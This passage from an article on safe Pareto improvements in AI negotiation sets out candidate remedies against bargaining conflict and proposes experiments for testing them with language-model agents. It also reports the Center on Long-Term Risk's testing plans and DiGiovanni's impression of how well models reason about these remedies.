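| Locks that open on conflict | Whether rivals demand more when they know a lock will open | Little, since the software controls the lock |
| Surrogate goals | A second model that chooses which threat to make | Whether an opponent would trust a goal it cannot inspect |
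| Renegotiation programs | Short programs that both agents can read | Whether models hold the beliefs that the theory requires |
| Token games | The same game with and without tokens | Whether agents would agree on one improvement among many |

The experimenter could measure how much a fallback tempts agents to demand more by running the 100-point game with a 40-point fallback and telling only half the agents about it in advance. If the informed agents locked more often, the fallback would be encouraging the clashes it was meant to make less harmful. For token games, the experimenter should first check that models choose "dare" equally often in both versions, because the guarantee depends on it.

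The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement later, overlook an improvement that would clearly help, or make definite mistakes when reasoning about one. The tests would begin with chat conversations, then move on to agents that negotiate through sub-agents, and then to simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy. The Center also hopes to show that simple measures, such as including an explanation in the prompt, improve the models' behaviour.

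So far, DiGiovanni has found models "mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs", even when given substantial context. This is an informal impression and could soon be out of date. Poor reasoning about SPIs matters most for renegotiation programs and token games if the agents have to design or choose the improvement themselves. It matters less for the boomerang protocol, whose rules the software enforces, and for the three-step method, which worked with models that had little understanding of surrogate goals.

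An experiment could also test whether a remedy only moves the race earlier. DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments, and the token game with an outside investor has a similar requirement. The experimenter could announce that a remedy will take effect on turn three and allow final locks on turns one and two. If agents rush to lock before turn three, the remedy has moved the race earlier. If they wait, that would suggest they see little to gain from avoiding the remedy, at least in a game this simple.
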